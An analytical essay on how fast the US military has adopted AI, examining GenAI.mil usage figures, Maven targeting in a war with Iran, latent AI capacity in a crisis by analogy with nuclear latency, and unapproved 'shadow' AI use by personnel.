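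James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, gave a better estimate of daily use. He said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million "power users" seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day", Harper reported. Half a million is one in six personnel. The estimate is rough, and it would have been too high in the spring. If half a million people had each sent one prompt per working day, they would have accounted for nearly all the prompts up to late May, leaving almost none from other users.

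The 2 million figure is harder to explain. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed it to the Pentagon's top AI officer a day or so after Mazol spoke. The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the portal, so the two officials were not counting the same thing at the same time. Mazol may have repeated an old total, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number in early July. Or the weekly figure may count a person once for each model they used. Until the Pentagon explains how it counts users, it is safer not to treat the weekly figure as a measure of growth.

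The starting figure of 80,000 is also doubtful. Michael dates it to December 2025, while Mazol dates it to the start of President Trump's second term, eleven months earlier. It also matches the number of people who tried NIPRGPT in its first three months. It cannot include everyone who had used generative AI at the Pentagon by December 2025, because 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT alone. Growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million is the 1,775 percent increase that officials advertise, but growth from 700,000 would be 114 percent.

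GenAI.mil still grew much faster than NIPRGPT on a like-for-like comparison, passing a million users in two months, while NIPRGPT took a year and a half to reach 700,000.

### Access and routine use

Staff got access to the tool almost immediately, but training took longer. According to Joint Base San Antonio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed staff on launch day to say the tool was on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 AI users, and there was a waiting list.

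Estimates of the share of staff who have used GenAI.mil depend on who counts as staff. Mazol used a workforce of 3 million and Michael 3.5 million, while Marcuse's percentage implies about 4 million. The same 1.7 million users are therefore 57, 49 or 42 percent of staff. The portal covers only unclassified work so far. Mazol said the Pentagon is going to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks.

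Marcuse argues that the Pentagon is now ahead of most large companies in using AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, cites a Census Bureau survey in which 19.5 percent of US companies used AI in May 2026. That figure is not directly comparable with the Pentagon's, which counts people rather than organizations. By the survey's measure, the Pentagon became an adopter many years ago, when one of its offices first used AI. Michael described the Pentagon's progress more modestly, telling the Hudson Institute that it was trying to catch up with "what's basic in the commercial world".

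Most of the known military uses of generative AI are clerical. Staff use it to summarize meetings and prepare budgets, and the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is meant for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. One of its first suggested uses was filling in travel forms.

### Changed workflows

The evidence on whole workflows comes mostly from the people promoting the tool. CDAO says users have cut many tasks "from months to days", but does not say how many tasks or how it measured the change. According to Collins, the GenAI.mil task force is streamlining workflows in the XVIII Airborne Corps.

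The total effect is hard to judge from Michael's example of a report to Congress that takes five hours of staff time instead of 200. Rogelberg notes that Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 130 people. That would be welcome, but small for an organization of 3 million.

The savings could add up across many other kinds of paperwork. Major Michael Kanaan of the Air Force, who then worked in the Pentagon's AI office, told an advisory board in 2024 that AI would have its most profound effects in back-office work, at least in the short term. That is plausible for such a large bureaucracy. But Rogelberg also cites analysts who found that AI was saving workers in private companies up to an hour a day with little or no gain in productivity.

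The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had published no error rates or assessment of the quality of GenAI.mil's output. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on government AI in March, but the findings Rogelberg describes concern privacy and false information across the government. To show that GenAI.mil improves the Pentagon's work, someone would have to compare staff hours and mistakes in similar offices with and without it. A low error rate matters as much as speed, because an official who has to check every figure in a five-hour draft may use up much of the time saved.

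### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven is the best evidence that AI has changed military operations, because there are figures on it from a real war. According to one official cited by Steckler, the number of targets the military could process a day rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with Claude. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war.

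That is an average of about 340 strikes a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven's operators could have processed 190,000 targets in the same period, more than 14 times as many as US forces hit. Commanders may reject many processed targets, and the opening days were probably busier than average. But once Maven could process thousands of targets a day, aircraft, munitions or commanders' choices probably limited the campaign more than the software did.

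The figures also suggest that the older technology, computer vision, mattered more than Claude. A force that processed fewer than 100 targets a day could not have kept up with 340 strikes a day unless it had prepared many of the targets before the war. Computer vision alone would have closed that gap. The further increase in capacity from Claude may have allowed better choices or freed analysts for other work, but the number of strikes is not evidence that it did.

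Michael gave a different account of AI's role. According to DefenseScoop, he said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to strike by accounting for the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. The two accounts are consistent only if "processing" a target mostly means preparing and scheduling a strike on something people have already chosen. Both come from officials with an interest in how the public sees military AI, and neither includes data that outsiders can check.

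To support the objection that faster strikes brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting, Steckler compares the campaign to the bombing of Vietnam, where counts of sorties and bombs were a notoriously poor measure of success. The comparison is a good reason not to treat 13,000 strikes as proof of effective use. It is weaker evidence that adoption was slow, because a tool can spread fast and work well even in a war whose aims bombing cannot achieve.

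The point about ways of fighting is more relevant to adoption. Maven sped up one part of a familiar kind of air campaign, which is clearly a change in workflow. A change in the way of fighting would also show up in new kinds of units, new doctrine or a different division of work between commanders and staff. Harper reports that more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, so it could still lead to those changes.

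### The claim of unprecedented speed

Kreps (2025), a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in *AI on the Frontline* that AI has moved from research to combat "at unprecedented speed". Kreps contrasts AI with early laser-guided bombs and the Navy's first attempts to network its ships, which spent years in trials or minor roles after the technology worked. Maven went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year.

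Kreps compares the time until laser-guided bombs became central to operations with the time until Maven was first used. These are different stages of adoption, and the table shows how much the choice of starting point and milestone matters.

| Technology | Starting point | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the US Navy | The Navy could have used it, 1899 | The fleet had integrated it | About 15 years |
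| Submarines | First modern ones, around 1900 | All leading navies had substantial fleets | About 13 years |
| Maven | Program began, 2017 | First live use | Under 1 year |
| Maven | Program began, 2017 | Central to a large air campaign | About 9 years |
| Chatbots at the Pentagon | ChatGPT's public release, late 2022 | 1 million people had used GenAI.mil | Just over 3 years |
| GenAI.mil | Launch order, October 2025 | 1 million people had used it | About 4 months |

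Before the 54-day sprint that Marcuse celebrates, the Pentagon spent almost three years studying and testing chatbots, and the Army blocked one. Chatbots still went from public release to a million military users in three years, far faster than radio or submarines spread. But radio and submarines required new equipment and specialist crews. Email or the web browser would be a fairer comparison, though neither Kreps nor Marcuse makes it.

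Soldiers have also adopted commercial products quickly before. Kreps gives the example of consumer GPS receivers, which spread informally among soldiers in the 1990s, before standard training and maintenance were in place. Generative AI may have reached more people sooner than GPS receivers did.

The evidence therefore supports Kreps's claim well for access and first use, but not for deeper change. Kreps does not say that doctrine has kept up, and she worries mainly that training, oversight and testing lag behind, which could lead allied units to respond differently to the same computer recommendation. Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe also expect reorganization to take much longer than acquiring the technology. GenAI.mil is mainly evidence against the cruder view that a large military can't do anything quickly.

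### Ukraine, India and Israel

Some of the best evidence for fast military change comes from Ukraine. Its Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors for commanders. Kreps writes that Delta began as a top-down, NATO-sponsored program and then changed constantly during the war. Developers added features, including automated target recognition, while units were fighting, and updates arrived in days rather than months.

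Ukraine has gone further than the United States in changing how it fights, though its Delta system is not mainly generative AI. Ukraine is also under the pressure of a major war, so Delta is better evidence of what an armed force can do when it has to than of how fast the Pentagon will change in peacetime.

India and Israel both put military AI into operation quickly, while the rules for using it, or the public's knowledge of them, lagged behind. India deployed Akashteer, an AI-assisted air-defense network, in 2024 before it had fully written the procedures for using it, even though it was not fighting a major war. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems recommended targets on a very large scale, but public reports do not make clear what data Gospel uses.

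There is no comparable count of users for China, and the requests for bids that Probasco and her colleagues studied predate GenAI.mil. The United States may lead in giving office staff access to chatbots, but that does not show which country's forces have changed most.

### Why GenAI.mil moved faster

GenAI.mil had three advantages over most military technology. First, staff could open it on computers they already had, so the Pentagon did not have to manufacture or deliver anything. Second, companies had already built the models and made them familiar, and in 2025 Google and others agreed to offer federal agencies discounts. Third, staff learned from Hegseth's email and posters around the Pentagon that the tool was approved and that the secretary wanted them to use it.

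Like GenAI.mil, NIPRGPT ran on the existing unclassified network, was free to users and reportedly used versions of commercial models. But it came from an Air Force laboratory, and another service could block it. By February 2026, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. This suggests that orders from the top explain much of the difference in adoption. The comparison is imperfect because GenAI.mil also had newer models, more people had used chatbots at home by then, and the Air Force told NIPRGPT's users to switch to GenAI.mil.

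Horowitz's theory would predict the same result, because the portal was cheap for a military program and did not threaten anyone's command or require a new kind of unit.

The advantage of commercial delivery will also shrink as GenAI.mil moves beyond unclassified work. Michael says secret and top-secret work needs separate data centers, cut off from other networks, and the Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. Marcuse wants the Pentagon to find secure ways to use ordinary commercial data centers instead, which would also bring business to companies like Google. If Michael is right, the next stage will depend on construction, electricity and money from Congress, which all take longer to arrange than access to a website.

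## What a crisis could release

Peacetime adoption may be a poor guide to what an armed force would do in an emergency. Commercial AI keeps improving while budgets, rules and training hold back its military use. As a result, states build up latent capacity, which is military AI capability they could field quickly but have not. Examples might be a planning agent that works well but is approved only for unclassified work, or a drone that can hold its course without a radio link but belongs to an army that forbids using it that way.

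Latent capacity matters little if armed forces stay slow in a crisis. But if they speed up, two rivals that had looked slow for years could both change within months, just when each is watching the other most closely.

### The comparison with nuclear latency

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a bomb without having built one. In 1976, a couple of years after India exploded a nuclear device, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether India "had" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that it didn't really have one but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) wrote that the useful answer is a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce, and by when. A similar schedule for AI would list what a force could have working after a week, a month and a year.

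Some states have used nuclear latency to influence others. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general warned that an armed attack would lead Yugoslavia to build nuclear weapons, and added that the decision "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) distinguishes three versions of the strategy. A state can threaten to build a bomb if someone provokes it, threaten to build one and use it later in the same war, or leave its rivals unsure whether it already has one.

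AI is easier to copy than nuclear technology, which weakens the comparison between them. Eighteen countries have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Only seven succeeded, and they took an average of fifteen years to get a large plant. Anyone who has a finished AI model can copy it in seconds, although running the copies takes computers.

Enrichment plants are also buildings that spies can find and inspectors can visit. The US government knew about Iran's plant at Qom for three years before revealing it in 2009. Unlocking a setting on a drone or opening ten thousand new accounts leaves no physical evidence to photograph.

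Finally, unlike enriched uranium, which keeps for decades, a targeting model can become unreliable as soon as the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage. A state that stores AI capability for an emergency has to keep updating it, or much of it may no longer work.

### A surge in numbers

Suppose the AI capability that a military could use grows by 10 units a year, but the military fields only 4 units a year. After three years it could use 30 units but has fielded 12, which leaves a gap of 18. A crisis then begins, leaders waive the usual rules, and fielding rises to 48 units a year. Usable capability still grows by 10 units a year, so the gap shrinks by 38 units a year and closes in 18/38 of a year, or just under six months. In that time the military fields almost 23 units, which would have taken more than five years at its peacetime rate.

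The table varies the size of the surge. All the numbers are invented.

| Fielding rate in the crisis (units a year) | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 48 | Just under 6 months |
| 24 | About 15 months |
| 12 | 9 years |
| 10 or less | Never |

A force that tripled its peacetime fielding rate would still need nine years to catch up, because the technology would keep advancing. Latent capacity therefore matters in a crisis only if fielding speeds up by far more than that.

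By the end of a surge on that scale, about two-thirds of the AI capability the force used would be less than six months old, and few people would have much experience with it.

### Ukraine's approval times

Ukraine has come closest to a real surge. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* lists how long each stage of getting a weapon to the troops typically took before and after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

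| Stage | Before 2022 | Since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Often within 2 weeks for uncrewed systems, up to 3 months for other equipment |
| Contracting | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Manufacture and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

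The earlier system was at least as slow as the Pentagon's. Between 2014 and 2020 it met only 13 percent of the general staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment. Years of delay don't rule out a very fast response later.

The two-week approval in the table covers only the shortest stage. The last three rows add up to about 4.5 to 18.5 months for a finished drone prototype to reach the troops, down from 3.5 to 8 years before the war. Military units can also buy some equipment directly, which may be quicker.

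Ukraine got this speed partly by checking less. A manufacturer submits five documents, and the government approves the system for limited use during the war only. Officials expect every system to go through the full procedure once the fighting stops. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". This policy is sensible for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but much riskier for software that helps choose targets across a whole front.

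The change in Ukraine also took a threat to the country's survival. Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas region since 2014, but eight years of that smaller war brought only minor improvements to the system. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army and Marine Corps also took several years to start serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine, and hundreds of troops died during delays in supplying mine-resistant vehicles. A standoff over Taiwan, or another limited air war, might therefore release far less than the Ukrainian figures suggest.

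However, some things can speed up without a threat to survival. Ruzic cites a British minister's report that Britain's drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, although Britain was not at war. But the drones went to an army that already knew how to use them, and British forces would have found it harder to absorb them.

### LUCAS and the F-16

The American LUCAS attack drone went from contract to combat in under a year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth viewed it at a Pentagon display in July 2025, and US forces used it against Iran eight months later, according to Deccan Herald's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast tracked Pentagon procurement*. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’ for future Epic Fury* shows a row of the drones at a Middle East base on 23 November. Airforce Technology reports evaluations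 at an Army proving ground in December, so the Pentagon sent the first drones abroad before it had finished evaluating them.

LUCAS is weak evidence of what a crisis would add, because the contract, the evaluations and the first deployment all came before the war with Iran began. The scale is also unclear, because Central Command declined to say how many it had. At the reported price of about $35,000 each, the company's $30 million contract would buy fewer than 860. More capacity may come from other manufacturers, because the government owns the design and could give it to them, but nobody has yet shown how fast they could start production.

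The F-16 fighters sent to Ukraine show how a lack of trained people can delay the use of a weapon that is ready. Washington agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and some of Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterward. The first jets arrived in August 2024. Ukraine then needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. The process took well over a year, even though the aircraft was a proven design and Ukraine was fighting for its survival.

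A fighter jet is among the hardest weapons to learn, so the delay for some other weapons should be shorter. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. But it has over thirty training centers and years of experience, while the US Army's new three-week drone course runs only six times a year.

### What can surge and what cannot

Steckler expects a total war with a rival such as China to reduce most barriers to military AI but remove only some of them. Political objections would go first, followed by much of the paperwork. After Pearl Harbor, the US government took only weeks to create a board with sweeping power over industry. Officers would cling to familiar methods at first, then abandon them as losses mounted.

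Supply shortages would be much harder to fix. American drone makers depend on China for batteries, rare earths and the simple chips that run motors and sensors, so in a war with China they would be relying on the enemy for parts. Ukraine has tried for years to do without Chinese parts and has not fully managed it, even though its industry has grown from several dozen makers of uncrewed systems in 2022 to more than 900, according to the Snake Island Institute. The AI boom is also creating a shortage of engines, because builders of uncrewed ships now compete with data centers for engines from the same Caterpillar production lines.

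| Ingredient | Likely speed in a crisis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model, and user accounts | Hours to weeks | Computing power, especially on secret networks |
| Permissions | Minutes to days | A leader's willingness to accept the risk |
| Analysis of images and reports | Days to weeks | Poor data, and too few people to check the results |
| Trained crews | Months, or over a year for complex aircraft | Instructors, ranges and practice |
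| Factories and parts | Months to years | Skilled workers and foreign suppliers |
| Doctrine | Years, judging by Iraq and Afghanistan | Agreement on what works |
| Trust | Varies with experience | Seeing the system work, and knowing when it fails |

Permissions can change quickly because they don't depend on new equipment. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Steckler considers loose by design. A commander could move from approving each strike to approving a category of targets. The growth in Maven's targeting during the Iran war suggests that analysis can expand quickly too.

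How long the crisis lasts therefore matters a great deal. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. In two weeks, even a force fielding 48 units a year would add fewer than 2 of its 18 missing units if every unit needed crews and equipment. Almost everything released in that time would be software and authority. Officers would have more powerful tools and more freedom to use them, but the same training as before. In a war lasting years, factories and schools would matter more, and China would have an advantage in hardware because its companies already hold over 80 percent of the world's drone market.

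### Reassurance from latent capacity

Latent capacity could make peacetime safer. A government that is confident it can catch up quickly doesn't have to deploy a system it doubts just because its rival might. It can keep the system in trials, where a failure does little harm, and avoid giving the other side a reason to respond. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell made a similar proposal for nuclear weapons, in which the nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them. An attacker would still expect retaliation, and there would be no armed missiles to launch by mistake.

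Researchers disagree about how well nuclear latency has protected states without the bomb. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of Fuhrmann's findings, reports that states which hold back gain diplomatic benefits, while those pursuing a weapon risk preventive strikes. In Mehta and Whitlark's data, reported in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, latency invited coercion without producing deterrence. The disagreement may come partly from whether a study separates states that show restraint from those that don't. Fuhrmann's chapter theorizes that latency succeeds only when rivals know about the capability and the stakes are high, and that a state that merely threatens to build a bomb must also show visible restraint.

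AI meets two of these conditions poorly. Rivals can't easily see what a state's software can do, and they can't confirm that the state has left it switched off. Inspectors can visit Japan's nuclear plants, but they couldn't show that ten thousand drones will still wait for human permission next week. Rivals are therefore left doubting whether the capability is already in use, and Fuhrmann considers latent deterrence most likely to provoke the other side when it depends on doubt.

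The reassuring argument also depends on the surge working. Steckler thinks that what the US military can improvise during combat will matter far less than what it has already built, tested and trained with. If so, waiting is risky, which gives governments a reason to deploy early.

### The temptation to move first

Schelling thought Schell's kind of world would be nervous. Every former nuclear power would have plans to rebuild its weapons quickly and to strike its rivals' facilities before they could do the same. In a crisis, he wrote, "the urge to preempt would dominate". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that governments would weigh the consequences before rearming and that the urge could be resisted.

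In the surge example, latent capacity can give an advantage to the side that starts first. Suppose two rivals each have the gap of 18 units, and one begins its surge a month before the other. At the end of that month it has fielded 16 units while its rival has about 12.3, a lead of roughly 30 percent. The rival then surges too, but needs almost six months to catch up. If both had already fielded everything they could use, neither would gain anything by starting early.

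A temporary lead of 30 percent is very different from a monopoly on nuclear weapons and would rarely justify attacking a nuclear-armed state. An attacker would also have fewer useful targets. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered bombing a rival's nuclear plants, but no air raid could destroy every copy of an AI model. Schelling's warning is therefore less convincing for AI if it refers to starting a war.

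The argument is more convincing if moving first just means switching things on. Leaders could secretly loosen permissions or connect new agents, tell themselves this was only a precaution, and expect the other side to be doing the same. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* reproduced by the blog Isegoria (2026), Schelling describes how the steps to prepare for war in 1914 were also the steps to launch it, and looked that way to an enemy. Mobilization by railroad was at least visible. Cold War strategists wanted emergency preparations to be either unnoticeable, to avoid alarm, or so obvious that a rival could tell when none were under way. Software preparations may go unnoticed, but that also means a state that holds back can't prove it.

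### Untested systems at the worst moment

Haste has led to deaths in earlier wars. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and it lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, Marines had to rely on early M-16 rifles that often failed. Those faults appeared one aircraft or one rifle at a time, and the troops could see them.

A software fault can reach every unit on the same day. It can also be mistaken for correct output, for example if a model labels civilian trucks as missile launchers with high confidence. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) warns that general-purpose models fail in novel ways and are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. An enemy that could exploit these vulnerabilities would have strong reason to wait for a crisis to do so. If both sides had just expanded their use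 of AI, each might also mistake the other's malfunction for a deliberate move.

Normal testing would catch some of these faults, but leaders are most likely to skip it during a surge. Individual officers' judgment offers some protection, as when a warship captain put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis. But this safeguard is unreliable, because the same caution could keep a useful defense switched off.

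The United States and China, then, seem much more likely to rush to switch on AI tools that their own people barely understand than to plan a first strike to exploit a lead in AI. The danger of such a rush is greatest in a short crisis, when militaries can change permissions but don't have time to train people.

### Finding out before a crisis

Armed forces could test much of this in peacetime. One unit could receive an AI tool it has never used, take thirty days to prepare, and then join an unscripted exercise alongside a similar unit that has had the tool for a year. The exercise should include jamming and false data, since an enemy would use both. If the two units did about equally well, with similar error rates, governments could safely wait to adopt such tools. If the new users did much worse, governments could not rely on a plan to adopt them quickly later.

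War plans would show whether leaders see a reward for moving first. A plan to turn on AI tools only after an attack fits the reassuring view, while one that requires them to be running before fighting starts puts pressure on leaders to act early. Such plans are secret, but legislators with the right clearances could ask when the tools would be turned on.

The war with Iran may already have produced useful records. Investigators could compare when commanders widened permissions with when the fighting took place, and then check whether mistakes rose afterward. The dates would be informative even without the data on mistakes, because if commanders widened permissions before the first strikes, other governments will expect them to do so again.

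## When personnel use AI without approval

Soldiers and officials sometimes use AI tools without permission. In late January 2025, Pentagon employees used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on their work computers for at least two days before the agency that runs the department's networks moved to block the website. The next day, some employees saw a "Website Blocked" sign, but others could still open the site. DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored user data in China under Chinese law, according to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

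Military personnel's use of DeepSeek's chatbot is one of the clearest public cases of unsanctioned use, meaning the use of AI tools without formal approval. They used it the same month DeepSeek released it, so organizational friction did very little to delay its use.

### Why people go around the approval process

Kreps uses the term bottom-up or "shadow" adoption for cases where a unit adapts a commercial or open-source tool to its own needs without going through formal purchasing. She distinguishes it from programs that senior leaders sponsor, trials in exercises, and updates that developers make to an approved system during a war.

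Slow approval encourages personnel to use AI without permission because the public tool keeps improving while the official one is under review. During the months when ChatGPT was not yet available on GenAI.mil, anyone with a phone could use the public version.

Urgent work adds to the pressure to use unapproved tools. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reports that when the COVID-19 pandemic sent Pentagon staff home in 2020, some used unauthorized video apps and their own laptops because their offices were unprepared for so much remote work.

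The person who breaks the rule also bears little of the risk. An officer who drafts a performance review with a public chatbot saves an evening. If the text helps a foreign intelligence service, the harm falls on other people, and nobody may trace it. Managers may not object. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed Americans, reported by MarketingProfs, 59 percent said they used unapproved AI at work, and 57 percent said their manager knew and supported it. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use unapproved AI. Civilian offices don't handle military secrets, so these figures are only a rough guide to armed forces. But junior staff notice what their leaders do, and the Inspector General's review began with a request from senators about reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used the messaging app Signal for official business.

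### Experiments, adaptations and breaches

The conduct in Kreps's category varies a lot in seriousness. One of her examples is a US soldier in a Pacific exercise who paired a reconnaissance drone with a small attack drone to improve targeting. No directive or training covered the tactic, but nothing in her account suggests that it broke a rule, and armies usually praise this kind of local initiative.

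A permitted experiment has someone's agreement from the start. The Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, is one example, and DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) reports that the Army is keeping it alongside GenAI.mil for more specialized work. A breach violates a rule, such as the Pentagon policy that forbids staff to put nonpublic information into messaging services the department doesn't control, even if they seem secure. The policy allows exceptions for emergencies and other critical needs when official channels are inadequate.

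Whether unapproved AI use counted as adaptation or a breach has often depended on the person's service. When DeepSeek made the news, the Navy banned any use of it and said it already had guidance against using open-source AI for official work. The Air Force had no rule specific to DeepSeek, but it required staff to get approval before putting sensitive information into commercial chatbots. The Army had told its commands in 2024 to write their own rules, and discouraged outright bans.

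Whether staff were allowed to use DeepSeek also depended on how they reached it. Thousands of Pentagon staff were using it legitimately through Ask Sage, an authorized platform that did not connect them directly to Chinese servers, according to the platform's founder. Others had downloaded DeepSeek code to their workstations in autumn 2024, and security teams raised no concern because they had not noticed the link to China.

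It can be hard to tell from outside whether a use of AI was approved. Particle.news' *U.S. Army General Says He Regularly Uses ChatGPT for Command Decision Support* reports that Maj. Gen. William Taylor of the Eighth Army, the US Army's command in South Korea, described using AI for weekly reports and for models of decisions that affect readiness, rather than for combat decisions. The report doesn't establish whether he had approval or which version of ChatGPT he used. Informal use evidently extends beyond the junior ranks, since *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a Wharton School study (Stiles and Netessine, 2025), lists generative AI at the level of senior commanders as "Disparate or Informal" and in intelligence, logistics and administration as "In-Process".

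Few cases of unapproved AI use have been documented in other armed forces. Wullman reports in *Like ChatGPT, only secret* that Israel's military has an approved chatbot called Genie on its closed internal network, but that shows only that soldiers have an alternative to unapproved tools. There seems to be no well-documented British case, and no public survey of soldiers in any of these forces about unapproved AI. Older technologies offer better evidence of how such use develops.

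### GPS receivers in the Gulf War

The US Army owned about 500 GPS receivers, all demonstration models, when it deployed to the Gulf in 1990, according to *GPS Goes to War* (Dissinger 2008). When the ground war began in February 1991, only 3,000 of VII Corps' 40,000 vehicles had a receiver. One of the issued sets weighed eight kilograms and cost $45,000, according to *Scientific American*.

To cross a desert without landmarks, units and individual soldiers ordered GPS receivers directly from manufacturers, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), and some parents mailed receivers to the front. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2010) reports several hundred of these private sets, at up to $4,000 each.

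The Pentagon accommodated troops who had brought civilian GPS receivers or received them from their families. It bought more than 10,000 civilian receivers of its own and stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal so that troops could get the full benefit of their sets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. Any enemy with a civilian receiver could also use the improved signal, which was why the Pentagon had degraded it.

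Privately bought GPS receivers were a small addition to the official purchase, and commanders had seen the need for themselves, so it isn't clear that soldiers' purchases changed policy, though they did show that the demand was real. Lt. Gen. Frederick Franks, who commanded VII Corps, later called GPS receivers "invaluable" for keeping his forces from firing on each other.

### Messaging apps in Ukraine and Russia

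Ukrainian soldiers coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. Kreps notes that even encrypted apps leaked metadata, such as who was talking to whom, and left records of decisions scattered across private phones.

In September 2024, two and a half years into the full-scale war, Ukraine banned Telegram on the official devices of soldiers, officials and critical infrastructure workers, except those who needed it for their duties. Ukrinform's *Ukraine restricts use of Telegram by military and government agencies* reports that Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, presented evidence that Russian agencies could read users' messages, including deleted ones. Other officials said Russia used the app to spread malware, locate people and adjust missile strikes. The ban did not cover private phones. It also did not name WhatsApp or Viber, which Ukrainian forces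 often used too, according to Meduza (2024).

In Russia, the technology that troops used differed sharply from what the military had officially adopted. According to Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, the country has spent decades and hundreds of billions of rubles on a secure digital network to link headquarters, scouts and artillery, and the network still doesn't fully work. Soldiers used Telegram groups to send coordinates and organize air defenses, and smuggled Starlink satellite terminals to relay drone video. The Kremlin repeatedly denied that they used either. An analyst who judged Russia's battlefield communications by its official program would have missed much of what the troops relied on.

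The troops then lost both within weeks. In February 2026 SpaceX, which owns Starlink, began disabling unregistered terminals in Ukraine, and Russia's internet censor slowed Telegram. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience rather than collapse, because units still had radios and cables. But after some Russian units ordered soldiers to delete Telegram in March, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, expected a crisis of command to deepen, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian military police are checking soldiers’ phones for Telegram*. A force can also lose an approved tool, as the Pentagon's removal of Claude shows, but planners are less likely to prepare a replacement for a tool that nobody officially uses.

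A public chatbot is more like Telegram than a GPS receiver, because everything a user types goes to the company that runs it, while a GPS receiver only picks up a signal. Chatbots also draw inferences and shape decisions, often without leaving a record, as Thomson Reuters points out in its account of "shadow AI." Neither older technology had this problem.

### What the force can't see

Suppose a staff officer pastes forty patrol reports into a public chatbot and asks for a one-page summary. The summary leaves out the only report of mines on a certain road, and a convoy takes that road.

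Investigators would find a page with the officer's name on it and no sign that a model wrote it. Even if the officer admitted using the chatbot, the company might have changed the model since, so nobody could reproduce the mistake. Other headquarters might be using the same tool for the same job, but no list of users exists, so nobody could warn them. The forty reports would also be on company servers that no military security team had checked.

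Units would also lose a common standard for summarizing reports. If one brigade's software left out some mines while a neighboring brigade, working by hand, listed every one, the division above them could wrongly conclude that the first brigade's roads were safer.

Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to include the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence, and she notes that unapproved commercial tools won't produce such records. Rules alone may not recover the missing information. Pentagon staff who send an official record from a private account must already copy it to an official account within 20 days, but the Inspector General found that they did not do so consistently.

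Approval doesn't guarantee any of this, however. A week after GenAI.mil opened, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported service members saying they did not know who could see their questions or how long the system kept them. NATO members also apply different confidence thresholds to AI systems they have officially deployed. The advantage of an approved tool is that someone has the access and authority to fix such problems.

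### Whether GenAI.mil drew people back

The Inspector General treats unapproved messaging as partly the result of a lack of suitable approved tools. Its first recommendation is that the Pentagon provide tools that meet staff's needs and have "a user-friendly interface". Kreps argues the same about AI tools, and adds that units should report any unapproved ones they still use so that commanders at least know about them.

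GenAI.mil is the largest test of this idea so far. The closest thing to evidence on the result is DefenseScoop's interviews, which are encouraging. Troops in ordinary units were trying the portal, including some who had used only public chatbots for emails, award nominations, performance reviews and orders. They were now allowed to enter sensitive unclassified information. When ChatGPT was added to the portal, people who preferred it got a version that keeps their data inside the Pentagon's environment and does not use it for training, according to Fortune (2026).

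One infantry corporal, who had previously used only commercial models, said he wrote his company's standard procedures with AI and got credit from his superiors. He said the AI covered points he had not considered, and that he still checked everything. Headquarters can learn from work like this where AI is useful in the lower ranks, which a requirements office might take years to find out.

But the interviews took place in the portal's first days and don't show how many people stopped using public tools. Some had reasons not to switch. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use GenAI.mil until someone explained which tasks it was for. A defense official complained that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, the chatbot it was replacing.

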